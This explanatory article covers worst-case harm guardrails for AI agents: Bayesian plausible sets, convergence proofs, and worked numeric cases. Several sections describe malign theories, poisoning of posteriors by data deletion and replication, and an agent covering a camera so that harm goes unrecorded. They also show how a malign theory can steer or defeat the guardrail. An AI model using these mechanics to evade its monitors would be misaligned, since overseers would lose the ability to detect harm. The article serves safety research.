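# Worst-case harm guardrails and adversarial hypotheses

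## How a worst-case harm guardrail works and what a malign theory is

A worst-case harm guardrail is a proposed safety check for AI systems. Before the system takes an action, the guardrail checks it against many theories of how the world works, and rejects it if any sufficiently probable theory predicts harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea a mathematical form. The paper is part of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's wider research programme.

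Worst-case harm guardrails are meant to address a weakness of ordinary testing. As Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, tests are spot checks. They can reveal that something is wrong, but passing them does not show what a system will do in situations nobody tried, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. These guardrails instead assess every action at run time.

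An agent proposes actions, and the guardrail accepts or rejects each one. In their simulations, Bengio and colleagues let the agent draw only from the actions that had passed the check, and the run ended if none had. Outside a simulation, the designer has to provide a fallback for when the guardrail rejects every proposal, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person.

### Theories, weights and harm

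In this literature, a theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the system's observations arise. It also assigns a probability of harm to each action in each situation. For a robot arm in a warehouse, a theory might assign a probability to every possible next state of the warehouse after a given movement. The movement's probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of the next states in which the arm has injured someone.

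Harm is a yes-or-no event. Bengio and colleagues leave open what counts as harm and let each theory interpret it, so two theories can make the same predictions about where every box will land but differ on whether the result is harmful. The designer sets a harm threshold, C, which is the highest probability of harm the guardrail allows for an action. If C is 0.1, an action may carry a risk of up to 10 percent.

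The system does not know which theory is true, so it spreads its belief over many. It starts from a prior, which is the weight each theory has before any data come in. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior that favours simplicity, in which each theory is written as a computer program and its weight halves with every extra bit of length. The system then uses Bayes's rule to update the weights as data arrive. It multiplies each theory's prior weight by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new weights are the posterior.

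Theories that predict badly soon lose almost all their weight. If one theory gives each day's observation a probability of 0.9 and a rival gives it 0.6, the better theory's weight relative to the rival's grows by a factor of 1.5 each day, and by a factor of about 58 over ten days.

If two theories have made the same predictions about every observation so far, the ratio of their weights is still the one set by the prior, however much data has arrived. They may still make different predictions about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a pair in which one theory takes the harm signal in the data to mark harm that has occurred, and the other takes it to mark harm that the recording equipment has registered. The data can't distinguish these theories while the equipment works, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone tampers with it.

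The true theory is the one that generates the data. The guardrail's mathematical guarantees require the system to include this theory from the start, with a prior weight above zero. Statisticians call this assumption realizability.

### Why heed the most alarmed member of the committee

Bengio and colleagues use a thought experiment to defend letting one alarming theory outweigh any number of reassuring ones. A committee of "wise" humans has to judge whether an action is safe. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose.

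The committee could take a vote, which amounts to averaging the members' estimates of the harm. That works if the majority agrees with the member who is right, but otherwise the committee outvotes the one person who has seen the danger. It could instead use the highest estimate. Since one of the members is right, the correct estimate cannot exceed the highest one. An action that passes this stricter check is therefore also acceptable under the correct theory, and the committee doesn't need to know which member holds that theory.

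Suppose there are ten members and C is 0.1. Nine of them put the probability of harm at 1 percent and the tenth puts it at 60 percent. The average is 6.9 percent, so a rule that averages the estimates allows the action, while a rule that uses the highest estimate blocks it. If the dissenter is right, the averaging rule has allowed an action that will probably cause harm. If the dissenter is wrong, the stricter rule has blocked a harmless action, and the committee may never learn of its mistake because nobody takes the action.

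Real theories do not fit the data equally well, so a theory's influence has to depend on its posterior weight. The two ways of judging then become two guardrails:

- An averaging guardrail rejects an action if the average harm probability, with each theory counting in proportion to its posterior weight, exceeds C.
- A worst-case guardrail rejects an action if the highest harm probability in the plausible set exceeds C. The plausible set contains the theories whose posterior weight is high enough for their harm predictions to count.

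The worst-case rule has to be limited to plausible theories because, for any action, some possible computer program predicts disaster. If every program counted, the guardrail would reject every action. The plausibility cut-off, α, sets how much weight a theory needs to enter the set. A smaller α admits more theories, which makes the set more likely to include the true theory but also more likely to include a needlessly alarming one.

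Bengio worries much more that a neural network approximating the posterior will overlook a probable theory than that it will include an improbable one. If it overlooks a probable theory, the system may be confidently wrong about harm. If it includes an improbable one, he expects the system only to become more cautious than it should be, since the true theory is still in the set. This view is sensible for theories that are wrong at random, but it is less obviously right for a theory whose errors serve someone's purpose.

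### Where malign theories come from

A malign theory fits the data well but, at chosen moments, makes predictions that serve to manipulate whoever relies on them. These misleading predictions have to be rare or concern matters that the data never test, because a theory that misled the system every day would lose its weight as fast as the bad predictor in the calculation above and would then be no threat. If a malign theory is in the plausible set and gives an action a harm probability above C, the guardrail rejects the action. A rejection that rests on one theory is called a veto.

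In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a theory could arise from the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter computer programs more weight. Some very short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve inside them. In Mark Xu's retelling, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, these beings work out that someone elsewhere makes decisions with this prior. They simulate that person's world, make their own universe output accurate predictions about it, and alter the predictions when an important decision comes up. The deception comes from the beings themselves, so it adds nothing to the program's length. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a variant in which a predictor treats its training data as coming from a simulation, which lets whoever runs such simulations influence its predictions. Researchers dispute how much weight theories like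 these would get. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a prior for simplicity would penalise them heavily.

A malign theory can also have a more mundane origin in planted evidence. The theory need not contain a schemer, because someone outside it tampers with the data until a false theory with convenient predictions looks probable. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, showed that an attacker can steer a posterior towards a chosen target by deleting some true observations and duplicating others, without fabricating any. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, studied attacks meant to change a decision. Their attacker knows the data, the prior and the decision-maker's values, and can make a limited number of deletions and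 extra copies. A Bayesian decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected value, so the attacker only has to raise one option's expected value above another's and can ignore every other feature of the posterior. In their experiments, deleting a handful of observations could reverse a decision.

Those experiments used ordinary statistical models, and neither paper deals with harm guardrails, but the mechanism carries over to any system that acts on a posterior. Because posterior weights add up to one, tampering that lifts a false theory into the plausible set takes weight from other theories, possibly including the true one. Simulated schemers alone do not have this effect. Bengio therefore assumes that the training data are genuine. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) similarly require that nobody has curated the observations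 adversarially. Their requirement applies to a later design called Scientist AI, in which a guardrail checks a single harm estimate, averaged over the posterior, before the system releases an output. They set aside, as a separate concern, the possibility that someone has engineered the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself leads to harm.

A theory can also be alarmist without anyone intending it. The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list in their 2024 paper is that some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with the data, however large the dataset. For example, a theory might match ordinary experience in every respect, except that it predicts an explosion if someone opens one particular valve, which nobody has ever opened. If the theory has enough weight to enter the plausible set, the guardrail rejects every proposal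 to open the valve, so nobody makes the observation that would refute the theory. This theory is not strictly malign, because it serves nobody's ends, but it can have the same effect on the guardrail.

The guardrail uses two numbers for each theory, a posterior weight and a harm probability. If three theories each have a weight of 0.02 and give an action a harm probability of 0.9, the guardrail treats the action the same way whether that harm probability comes from simulated beings with an agenda, a saboteur's edits to the dataset or a superstition about a valve. The origin does matter when choosing a remedy. Careful vetting of the data can remove planted evidence, but it does nothing about a short program that simulates scheming beings.

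### Malign theories and adversarial inputs

A malign theory is easily confused with an adversarial input, which is a better-known problem. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attacker exploits a flaw in a model that has already finished training. Naveiro and colleagues call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training data.

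A guardrail can have both problems. No practical system can weigh all theories exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect to use a neural network that approximates the calculation. They worry that the agent might learn to find loopholes, which are dangerous actions for which the network happens to output a low risk. More computing power can reduce this problem by making the approximation more accurate, and an exact calculation would have no such loopholes. But even an exact calculation would keep the malign theory in the plausible set, because correct arithmetic on the given prior and data put it there.

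The damage can differ too. Through a loophole, a harmful action may pass even though the true theory is in the plausible set and predicts the harm, because the network gets the theories' predictions wrong. A malign theory in an exact posterior can't distort the other theories' predictions, but its own harm predictions can be too low or too high. If one is too low, can a harmful action be approved even though the true theory predicts harm? A prediction that is too high can block an action, since one high prediction is enough for a veto. Such vetoes might only deprive the system of some harmless actions, or they might steer it by removing alternatives until it takes the action that someone wanted.

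## What the proofs guarantee about harm

Under the worst-case rule, the guardrail judges an action by the highest harm estimate from any theory in the plausible set. As long as the true theory is in that set, adding a theory that understates harm can't cause a harmful action to be approved. The hard part is showing that the true theory will be in the set when the guardrail checks an action.

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues present two groups of results relevant to guarantees about harm. One group assumes that the observations are independent of each other. The worst-case guardrail is based on the other group, which drops that assumption.

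### Independent observations

Observations are independent and identically distributed when each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. A theory in this setting is a single probability distribution over observations. Bengio and colleagues assume a possibly infinite list of distinct theories, in which the true theory has a positive prior weight.

By their Proposition 3.1, the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1 with probability one as data accumulate, so from some point on it always has the largest weight. The proof uses a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. By that theorem, if nature had picked the true theory at random according to the prior, the posterior would converge on it, except perhaps for a group of theories whose combined prior weight is zero. A theory with a positive prior weight can't belong to that group.

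How quickly the true theory gains weight relative to a rival depends on how much their predictions differ. Suppose the true theory gives a 0.9 chance that a sensor reads "on" and the rival gives 0.6. An "on" reading multiplies the ratio of the true theory's weight to the rival's by 1.5, and an "off" reading divides it by 4. The logarithm of this ratio rises on average by 0.9 × ln 1.5 − 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.23, per observation. This average is the relative entropy between the two theories. A rival that starts with thirty times the true theory's weight loses its lead after roughly 15 observations. If the two theories differ only in a situation that comes up once in a million observations, the same lead lasts for roughly 15 million, so a malign theory that rarely misleads loses weight slowly.

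Proposition 3.3 turns this convergence into a bound on harm. For a given action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After some point, the estimate from this product rule is never lower than the true theory's harm probability.

To prove this, let w and h be the true theory's weight and harm probability, and let w′ and h′ be those of the theory the rule picks. The picked theory has the largest product, so w′h′ ≥ wh. Once the true theory has the largest weight, w ≥ w′, so wh′ ≥ w′h′. Therefore wh′ ≥ wh, and dividing by w gives h′ ≥ h.

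The proposition doesn't specify how many observations are needed before the bound holds, and the guardrail can't detect whether that number has been reached. It can detect only that some theory has the largest weight, which is also true when that theory is malign.

The assumptions also exclude some of the most worrying malign theories. The proposition requires a list of theories without duplicates, which rules out any theory that gives every observation the same probability as the true theory does and differs only about harm. It also requires each theory to be a single fixed distribution, which rules out any theory that predicts well until a chosen date and then changes. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) notes that every model has an alternative that matches it in the past but makes different predictions from some year onwards.

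### When observations depend on what came before

As an agent learns, its behaviour changes, which affects what it observes next, so it is unrealistic to assume that its observations are independent. In the second group of results, a theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so its predictions can change partway through, such as on day 1,000. These results also allow duplicate theories.

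With these theories on the list, the true theory is no longer guaranteed to outweigh its rivals, because a rival that agrees with it about every observation never loses weight relative to it. Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker result that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose too much of its weight.

The proofs use the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, which is 2 when the weight is 0.5 and 50 when the weight is 0.02. If the true theory generates the observations, this inverse is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not rise on average from one observation to the next.

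In the sensor example, suppose the true theory and its rival each have a weight of 0.5, so the inverse of the true theory's weight is 2. Under the true theory, an "on" reading has probability 0.9 and raises that theory's weight to 0.6, which lowers the inverse to 1.67. An "off" reading has probability 0.1 and lowers the weight to 0.2, which raises the inverse to 5. The average inverse after the reading is 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 5, which is still 2.

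The general proof follows the same steps. Bayes's rule multiplies the inverse of the true theory's posterior by a fraction. The numerator is the average probability that the theories gave the new observation, weighted by their posteriors, and the denominator is the probability that the true theory gave it. To average over possible observations, we multiply each fraction by the true theory's probability for that observation, which cancels the denominator, and add the results. The numerators sum to at most 1 because they are probabilities of different possible observations. So the average new inverse is at most the old one.

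The cancellation works whatever the rival theories predict, so the same proof applies whether a rival is a superstition about a valve or a simulated universe of scheming agents.

The next step is Ville's inequality, which *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes as an extension of Markov's inequality from a single time to an infinite time horizon. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching twenty times its average. By Ville's inequality, if such a quantity also does not rise on average, it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value.

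Applying this to the inverse weight gives Proposition 4.2. For any small failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the posterior weight never falls below 0.005.

Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse weight to a share price that is not expected to rise. If the price had more than a 5 percent chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could buy the share, sell it if that happened, and profit on average, which contradicts the assumption.

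Earlier papers used the same argument. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applied it to theories about how a human demonstrator chooses actions, in a theorem titled "Top Models Contain Truth". Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, used it to estimate the contents of an urn. In one example, the urn held 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and 61 draws were enough to show with 95 percent confidence that most of the balls were green. The confidence level holds even if the person drawing checks after every ball and stops whenever they like. A guardrail needs this property because it judges each of the agent's proposals, and the timing of those judgements may depend on the data.

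The floor in Proposition 4.2 can't be raised much in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only δ, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and the two theories make identical predictions from then on. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, that one observation cuts its weight to about 0.0055. The weight stays there forever because later observations can't distinguish the two theories.

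### From weights to a bound on harm

The floor gives two bounds on harm. The weaker one, Proposition 4.3, again takes the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and its harm probability, then divides it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at least the true harm probability at all times. This holds because the largest product is at least the true theory's own product, and the true theory's posterior weight never falls below the divisor.

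The divisor in this bound is small. With a prior weight of 0.1 and δ at 0.05, it is 0.005. If a theory with a posterior weight of 0.6 gives an action a harm probability of 0.05, the product is 0.03, and dividing it by 0.005 gives an upper bound of 6 on the probability of harm. This bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To bring it down to a harm threshold of 0.1, every product would have to be 0.0005 or less, so this theory would have to put the probability of harm below one in a thousand.

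The stronger bound uses the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight, heaviest first, and keep a running total of the weights. A theory enters the set if its weight is at least α times the running total up to and including itself:

weight of theory n ≥ α × (weight of theory 1 + … + weight of theory n)

The set always includes the theory with the largest weight, and if α is 1, it includes no other. It also includes every theory whose weight is at least α, because the running total never exceeds 1.

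The set is finite when α is above zero, because each theory added after the first multiplies the running total of the weights by at least 1/(1 − α), and that total can't go above 1. If the heaviest theory has a weight of 0.6 and α is 0.005, the set can hold at most 102 theories.

Proposition 4.4 states that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the plausible set at all times. This follows from the floor, which keeps the true theory's weight above α. Proposition 4.4 implies Proposition 4.5, which states that, with the same probability, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability at every time and for every action.

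The failure probability δ is the chance that misleading observations push the true theory out of the set at least once in the system's lifetime. If the true theory stays in the set, the bound holds for all actions at once, so the agent can't find an action whose harm the exact calculation underestimates, however hard it searches.

The harm threshold applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues note that if 25 actions each have a 0.1 probability of causing harm, at least one causes harm about 93 percent of the time. A system that acts thousands of times would need a far lower threshold.

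If the true theory gives an action a high harm probability, a malign theory can keep the guardrail from blocking that action only by displacing the true theory from the set. To do so, the malign theory would have to predict the actual observations better than the true theory does, and Proposition 4.2 limits the chance of this to δ. The limit holds only for genuine data, because data edited by a saboteur no longer comes from the true theory. The proof also does not prevent a malign theory from blocking a harmless action by giving it a high harm probability.

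### Three theories and one harmful action

A made-up case shows how the rules differ. The proposed action is in fact very likely to do harm, and the harm threshold C is 0.1. A malign theory has most of the weight, and a benign but mistaken theory has most of the rest.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm | Weight ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
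| Benign but mistaken | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.39 |
| True | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The averaging rule adds up the products and gets 0.052. This is below the threshold, so it approves the action.

The product rule picks the malign theory, which has the largest product (0.030), and uses its harm probability of 0.05, so it also approves. This does not contradict Proposition 3.3, which guarantees a bound only after the true theory has become the most probable one.

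The worst-case rule's decision depends on α. When α is 0.01, all three theories are in the plausible set, the highest harm probability is 0.90, and the guardrail rejects the action. When α is 0.05, the true theory drops out of the set because its weight is 0.02 of the running total. The highest remaining harm probability is then 0.05, and the guardrail approves the action.

Under the product rule, the action passes the guardrail only if the malign theory's harm estimate is between just over 0.03 and the threshold of 0.1. If that estimate were zero, the theory's product would also be zero, so the rule would pick the true theory and the guardrail would reject the action. Under the averaging rule, a lower estimate always helps the manipulator. Under the worst-case rule with α at 0.01, no estimate helps, because the set still includes the true theory's estimate of 0.90.

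With more data, the other two rules would eventually reject the action, provided that the true theory gains weight. If the weights of the two false theories stay in the same ratio, the product rule starts to reject the action when the true theory's weight reaches about 3.3 percent, and the averaging rule does so at about 7.6 percent. But if the malign theory and the true theory agree about everything the system observes, more data won't increase the true theory's weight relative to the malign theory's.

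The example also shows that a sensible-looking α can work by luck. If the true theory's prior weight was 0.1 and the designer wants δ to be 0.05, the proof requires α to be below 0.005. With α at 0.01, the guardrail caught the harmful action only because the true theory's weight had not fallen further.

### What the guarantee costs

The designer has to set α without knowing the true theory's prior weight, w, because that would require knowing which theory is true. Choosing α is therefore a bet that w is large enough. The proof gives a confidence of at least 1 − α/w. With α at 0.005, that is 95 percent if w is 0.1 and 50 percent if w is 0.01. If w is 0.005 or less, the lower bound is zero or negative, so the proof gives no guarantee.

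A prior weight of 0.1 is plausible when there are ten theories, but not when the theories are all possible computer programs. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of length, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior weight of 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. If δ is 0.05, α must then be below about 4 × 10^-32, and any theory with more weight than that can block an action.

The drawback can also be measured by how complicated a theory can be and still block actions. Suppose the system has seen so much data that the true theory has nearly all the weight. A rival theory that has matched it on every observation, but whose program is k bits longer, has a weight of about 2^-k, so it is in the plausible set as long as k is no more than about 104. A theory can therefore block actions even if its program is slightly more than twice as long as the true one's. The extra 104 bits, equal to thirteen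 characters of plain text, can describe an exception that the data don't cover.

The allowance grows with the complexity of the truth. If the true program takes L bits, rivals, including malign and alarmist theories, can be longer than it by L bits plus about 4, where the 4 comes from δ.

One hundred bits is probably too low. *Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it* estimated that the Standard Model, the physical theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, contains at least about 200 bits of unexplained information. At 200 bits, α would have to be below about 3 × 10^-62. The 200-bit estimate covers only physical laws and constants. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* measures a theory's complexity by the length of a program that also includes the initial conditions, and a guardrail needs a theory of harm as well.

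Bengio partly addresses this by suggesting a language for theories in which existing human knowledge can be cited briefly, so that specifying a published theory takes little more than its index in an encyclopedia. If the true theory can be built out of such pieces, its prior weight is much higher and α need not be so small. But false theories built from such pieces also gain prior weight. Bengio expects the data to eliminate bad human theories, but it can only eliminate those that conflict with it, not a wrong belief about something nobody has tried.

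Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keep a set of every theory whose posterior weight is still more than δ times its prior weight. The true theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its unknown prior weight is.

This works well for an urn, where keeping too many theories only widens the range of estimates. But in a harm guardrail, every theory would start in the set, however long its program, and stay until the observations counted against it. The guardrail would then reject nearly everything, which the plausibility cut-off is there to prevent.

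Bengio and colleagues also expect the plausible set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, because the system must determine how each theory ranks against the others. They still prefer it to the weak bound, which can be too high to be useful.

### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

The worst-case rule works best on the two theories about the harm signal introduced above, one about harm that occurs and one about harm that the equipment records. Bengio and colleagues use them to study tampering. If the recording is accurate except in a few situations that are hard to reach, an agent can try to bring about one of those situations. If it succeeds, the record will show no harm even though harm has occurred.

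As long as the equipment works, correct labels in the record don't favour the theory about actual harm over the theory about recorded harm, however many there are. Suppose the prior favours the theory about recorded harm by 19 to 1, and the agent proposes to cover a camera and then do something dangerous. If the theory about recorded harm gives this plan a harm probability of 0 and the theory about actual harm gives it 0.9, the weighted average is 0.045. An averaging guardrail with C at 0.1 approves the plan, and more data collected while the equipment works won't change the result.

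A worst-case guardrail can reject an action that tampers with the recording of harm. Until the first recording failure, the theory about actual harm and the theory about recorded harm describe the data equally well, so the argument that protects the true theory's weight protects both. With a small enough α, both are very likely to be in the plausible set. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can then block the first instance.

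The guardrail may stop protecting against tampering after a failure. Once someone has covered the camera, the data fit the theory about recorded harm. If harm occurs and the signal doesn't register it, the theory about actual harm has predicted wrongly, and a correct application of Bayes's rule reduces its weight, perhaps enough to remove it from the plausible set. The guardrail would then have lost the theory under which tampering counted as harmful.

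This veto, like the one from the superstition about the valve, comes from a theory that fits all the data and predicts harm from something that has never happened. A designer who raises α to remove the superstition's veto risks removing the warning about the camera too.

### If the true theory is missing

All these results assume realizability. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories: that the coin favours heads, or that it favours tails equally strongly. If the bias is 60 to 40, each head multiplies the ratio of the theories' weights by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5. The ratio never settles, and the system becomes almost certain of one theory and then the other, infinitely often. If the two theories differed on the harm of some action, both might be wrong, and the guardrail would then have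 no valid bound to apply.

If the data are independent and the true theory is missing, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. In the coin example, both theories are equally close, so this guarantees only that the weight stays with the pair. Closeness in this sense also guarantees little about harm, since a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and be badly wrong about one dangerous action.

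*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that assuming realizability makes the guarantee circular. Checking realizability requires verifying that one of the system's theories models the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm. The note claims that in open-ended domains, this is the same as verifying that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note under its rule against text written by language models, so the note is a weak source and only its reasoning can support its claim.

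The charge is too strong logically. The proof bounds harm without identifying the true theory, assuming that it is somewhere on a long list, which is much less than knowing which theory it is. Bengio also has an independent reason to expect this assumption, called realizability, to hold. He argues that if the system considers programs of any size and form, the list will include a correct explanation, or at least the best one that a human could conceive. The best human theory may not be enough, however, because the theorem requires the theory that actually generates the data, and the human one may be wrong about exactly the dangerous case.

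The objection is stronger against a system that someone could build, because such a system can't consider every program and nobody can check that its approximation includes the true one. A longer list of theories makes realizability more plausible, since the true theory is more likely to be on it, but it also spreads the prior weight more thinly. The designer then needs a smaller α, which lets more false theories block actions and makes the guardrail harder to use.

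The note's further claim that there is no approximate fallback without realizability is fair for the worst-case bound on general data, but it leaves out the result for independent data. The note is correct that the proofs require theories that can be numbered one by one. Computer programs meet this condition, but theories with a continuously adjustable quantity, such as the exact friction of a warehouse floor, do not. Rounding the quantity to a few decimal places may leave out the true value.

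Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend on a positive prior weight for the true theory. They also list the size of complete theories as an open problem, because a theory that explains all the evidence would usually be too large to work with. They hope future bounds will need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before doing something risky. Such bounds might no longer require one theory that gets the entire world right.

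When Bengio and colleagues announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one co-author expected readers to object that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, the component that supplies the posterior and the harm estimates. He agreed with that objection and thought Bengio probably would too. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

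In the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which defines safety relative to the posterior instead of the true theory. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a set of theories that omits the true one. Their theorems do not establish that the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. In the three-theory case, a predictor that reported the posterior's harm probability of 0.052 would be honest in their sense, even though the true probability is 0.90.

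## Worked cases: what one malign theory can block or steer

The proofs limit the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates the harm of an action. They don't limit how many harmless actions it rejects, or determine which of the remaining actions the agent then takes. Applying the rule to small made-up cases is enough to work out both, without assuming anything about where malign theories come from or how common they are.

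### More theories, fewer allowed actions

The worst-case rule allows an action only if it passes under every theory in the plausible set. Adding a malign theory while keeping all the others can therefore block more actions, but it can't unblock any, however safe the malign theory predicts they are.

An averaging guardrail lacks this property, which mathematicians call monotonicity. Suppose C is 0.1 and the other theories give an action an average harm probability of 0.15, so the guardrail rejects it. If a malign theory that predicts no harm then gets 60 percent of the weight, the average falls to 0.06 and the guardrail allows the action.

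The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski made the same observation in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) about a related rule he calls the consensus algorithm. The algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses, such as the hundred most probable, and makes a prediction only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks for feedback. If at least one hypothesis on the list is benign and as accurate as the rest, a malign hypothesis can only agree with it or block the prediction.

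The argument depends on the other theories staying in the set. In the earlier three-theory case, the malign theory had a weight of 0.60, the mistaken one 0.38 and the true one 0.02. Without the malign theory, the same evidence would give the mistaken theory 0.95 and the true theory 0.05. With α at 0.03, the true theory would be in the plausible set, and the guardrail would reject the action. Adding the malign theory pushes the true theory out of the set, and the guardrail approves the harmful action.

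This is unlikely if α is as small as the proofs require. A designer who picks a larger α for convenience can no longer assume that malign theories can only block.

### The same numbers with the labels exchanged

The three-theory case can also show what blocking looks like. The table keeps its numbers and exchanges the labels "true" and "malign".

| Posterior weight | Harm probability | Original label | Label after the exchange |
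|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Malign | True |
| 0.38 | 0.01 | Benign but mistaken | Benign but mistaken |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | True | Malign |

After the exchange, the action's true risk is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the guardrail should allow the action. With α at 0.01, the guardrail rejects it because the plausible set includes the theory with a weight of 0.02, under which the probability of harm is 0.90.

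The guardrail's only inputs are the weights and the harm probabilities, which are identical in the two cases. Any rule with only these inputs must therefore make the same decision in both, so it either blocks an acceptable action in one case or allows a harmful action in the other.

So if a designer gives a true theory with weight w the power to stop a harmful action, every other theory with weight w gets the same power. No formula avoids this. The system needs further information, such as a mentor's answer, to tell the cases apart.

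Paul Christiano described a case with the same symmetry in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the guardrail paper, wrote that post about imitating a human demonstrator. Suppose there are ten hypotheses about the human, one of them correct, and ten decisions to make. On one decision, the nine bad hypotheses all recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct hypothesis disagrees. On each of the other nine, a single bad hypothesis predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, while the rest agree with the correct one. Because every split is nine to one, the system can't tell which one is dangerous and has to consult the human on all ten decisions.

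Cohen replied that the symmetry isn't perfect, because bad hypotheses make wrong predictions along the way and the system can discard them. This helps a system that gets an answer from the human each time, but a guardrail that rejects the action gets no evidence about what the action would have done.

The two labellings need not be equally common. If the system's weights are well calibrated, a theory with a weight of 0.02 is true in one out of fifty such situations. The worst-case rule then blocks 49 acceptable actions for every harmful one it stops. That may be reasonable if the harm would be a catastrophe and the blocked actions are worth little, but not if the system can no longer do its job. The weights can also be badly calibrated, since they depend on a prior that may favour malign theories too much.

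Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, accept a similar drawback. Their method combines several generative models and tends to discard any output to which only one model assigns high probability, even if it is the best output, because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that looked like the most elegant design available when the US standards institute NIST standardised it, but turned out years later to contain a National Security Agency backdoor. Their method ignores a lone model's recommendation, whereas a worst-case guardrail acts on a lone theory's prediction of harm, but neither can distinguish an expert source from a malicious one.

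### How much weight a veto takes

The rules differ in how much weight a malign theory needs before it can block an action. The table shows this weight for each rule when an accurate theory puts the action's probability of harm at 0.001, the malign theory puts it at 1, and no other theory has any weight.

| Rule | C = 0.1 | C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Product | 0.1% | 0.1% |
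| Worst-case, α = 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When C is 0.1, a malign theory needs about twenty times as much weight under the averaging rule as under the worst-case rule. By the label-exchange argument, the same figures apply to a true theory that predicts harm with certainty when the other theory predicts almost none.

Under the product rule, a malign theory can block a safer action with less weight. When an accurate theory predicts almost no harm, its product of weight and harm probability is tiny, and the malign theory's product only has to exceed that.

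As C falls, a malign theory needs less weight to block an action under the averaging rule. In this example, once C is below about 0.006, it needs less weight under the averaging rule than under the worst-case rule. A system that acts thousands of times needs a very low C. But the proofs can require an α far below any practical C, and a malign theory then needs almost no weight to block an action under the worst-case rule.

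Under the worst-case rule, a theory in the plausible set can block an action with a mild prediction of harm. If C is 0.1, a harm probability of 0.11 is enough. Under the averaging rule, a theory with that prediction would need about 90 percent of the weight to block the action.

Mild predictions are also harder to refute. If other people take the action and nothing bad happens, a theory that predicted certain harm is refuted at once, but one that predicted harm with probability 0.11 loses only about 11 percent of its weight relative to a theory that predicted no harm. If it began with 2 percent of the weight, it would take about a dozen harmless trials to fall below an α of 0.005.

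A developer might train several models and use them as the plausible set. Demski gives the example of a training method that produces a safe system 10 percent of the time, and suggests that a consensus of around ten would give a high chance of safety. If the runs were independent, ten would include at least one safe model about 65 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent would take 29. But about 26 of those 29 models would be unsafe, and any malign ones could block the system's actions. Demski doubts that the runs would be independent, and if they weren't, the developer would need even more models.

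### Discarding the extreme estimates

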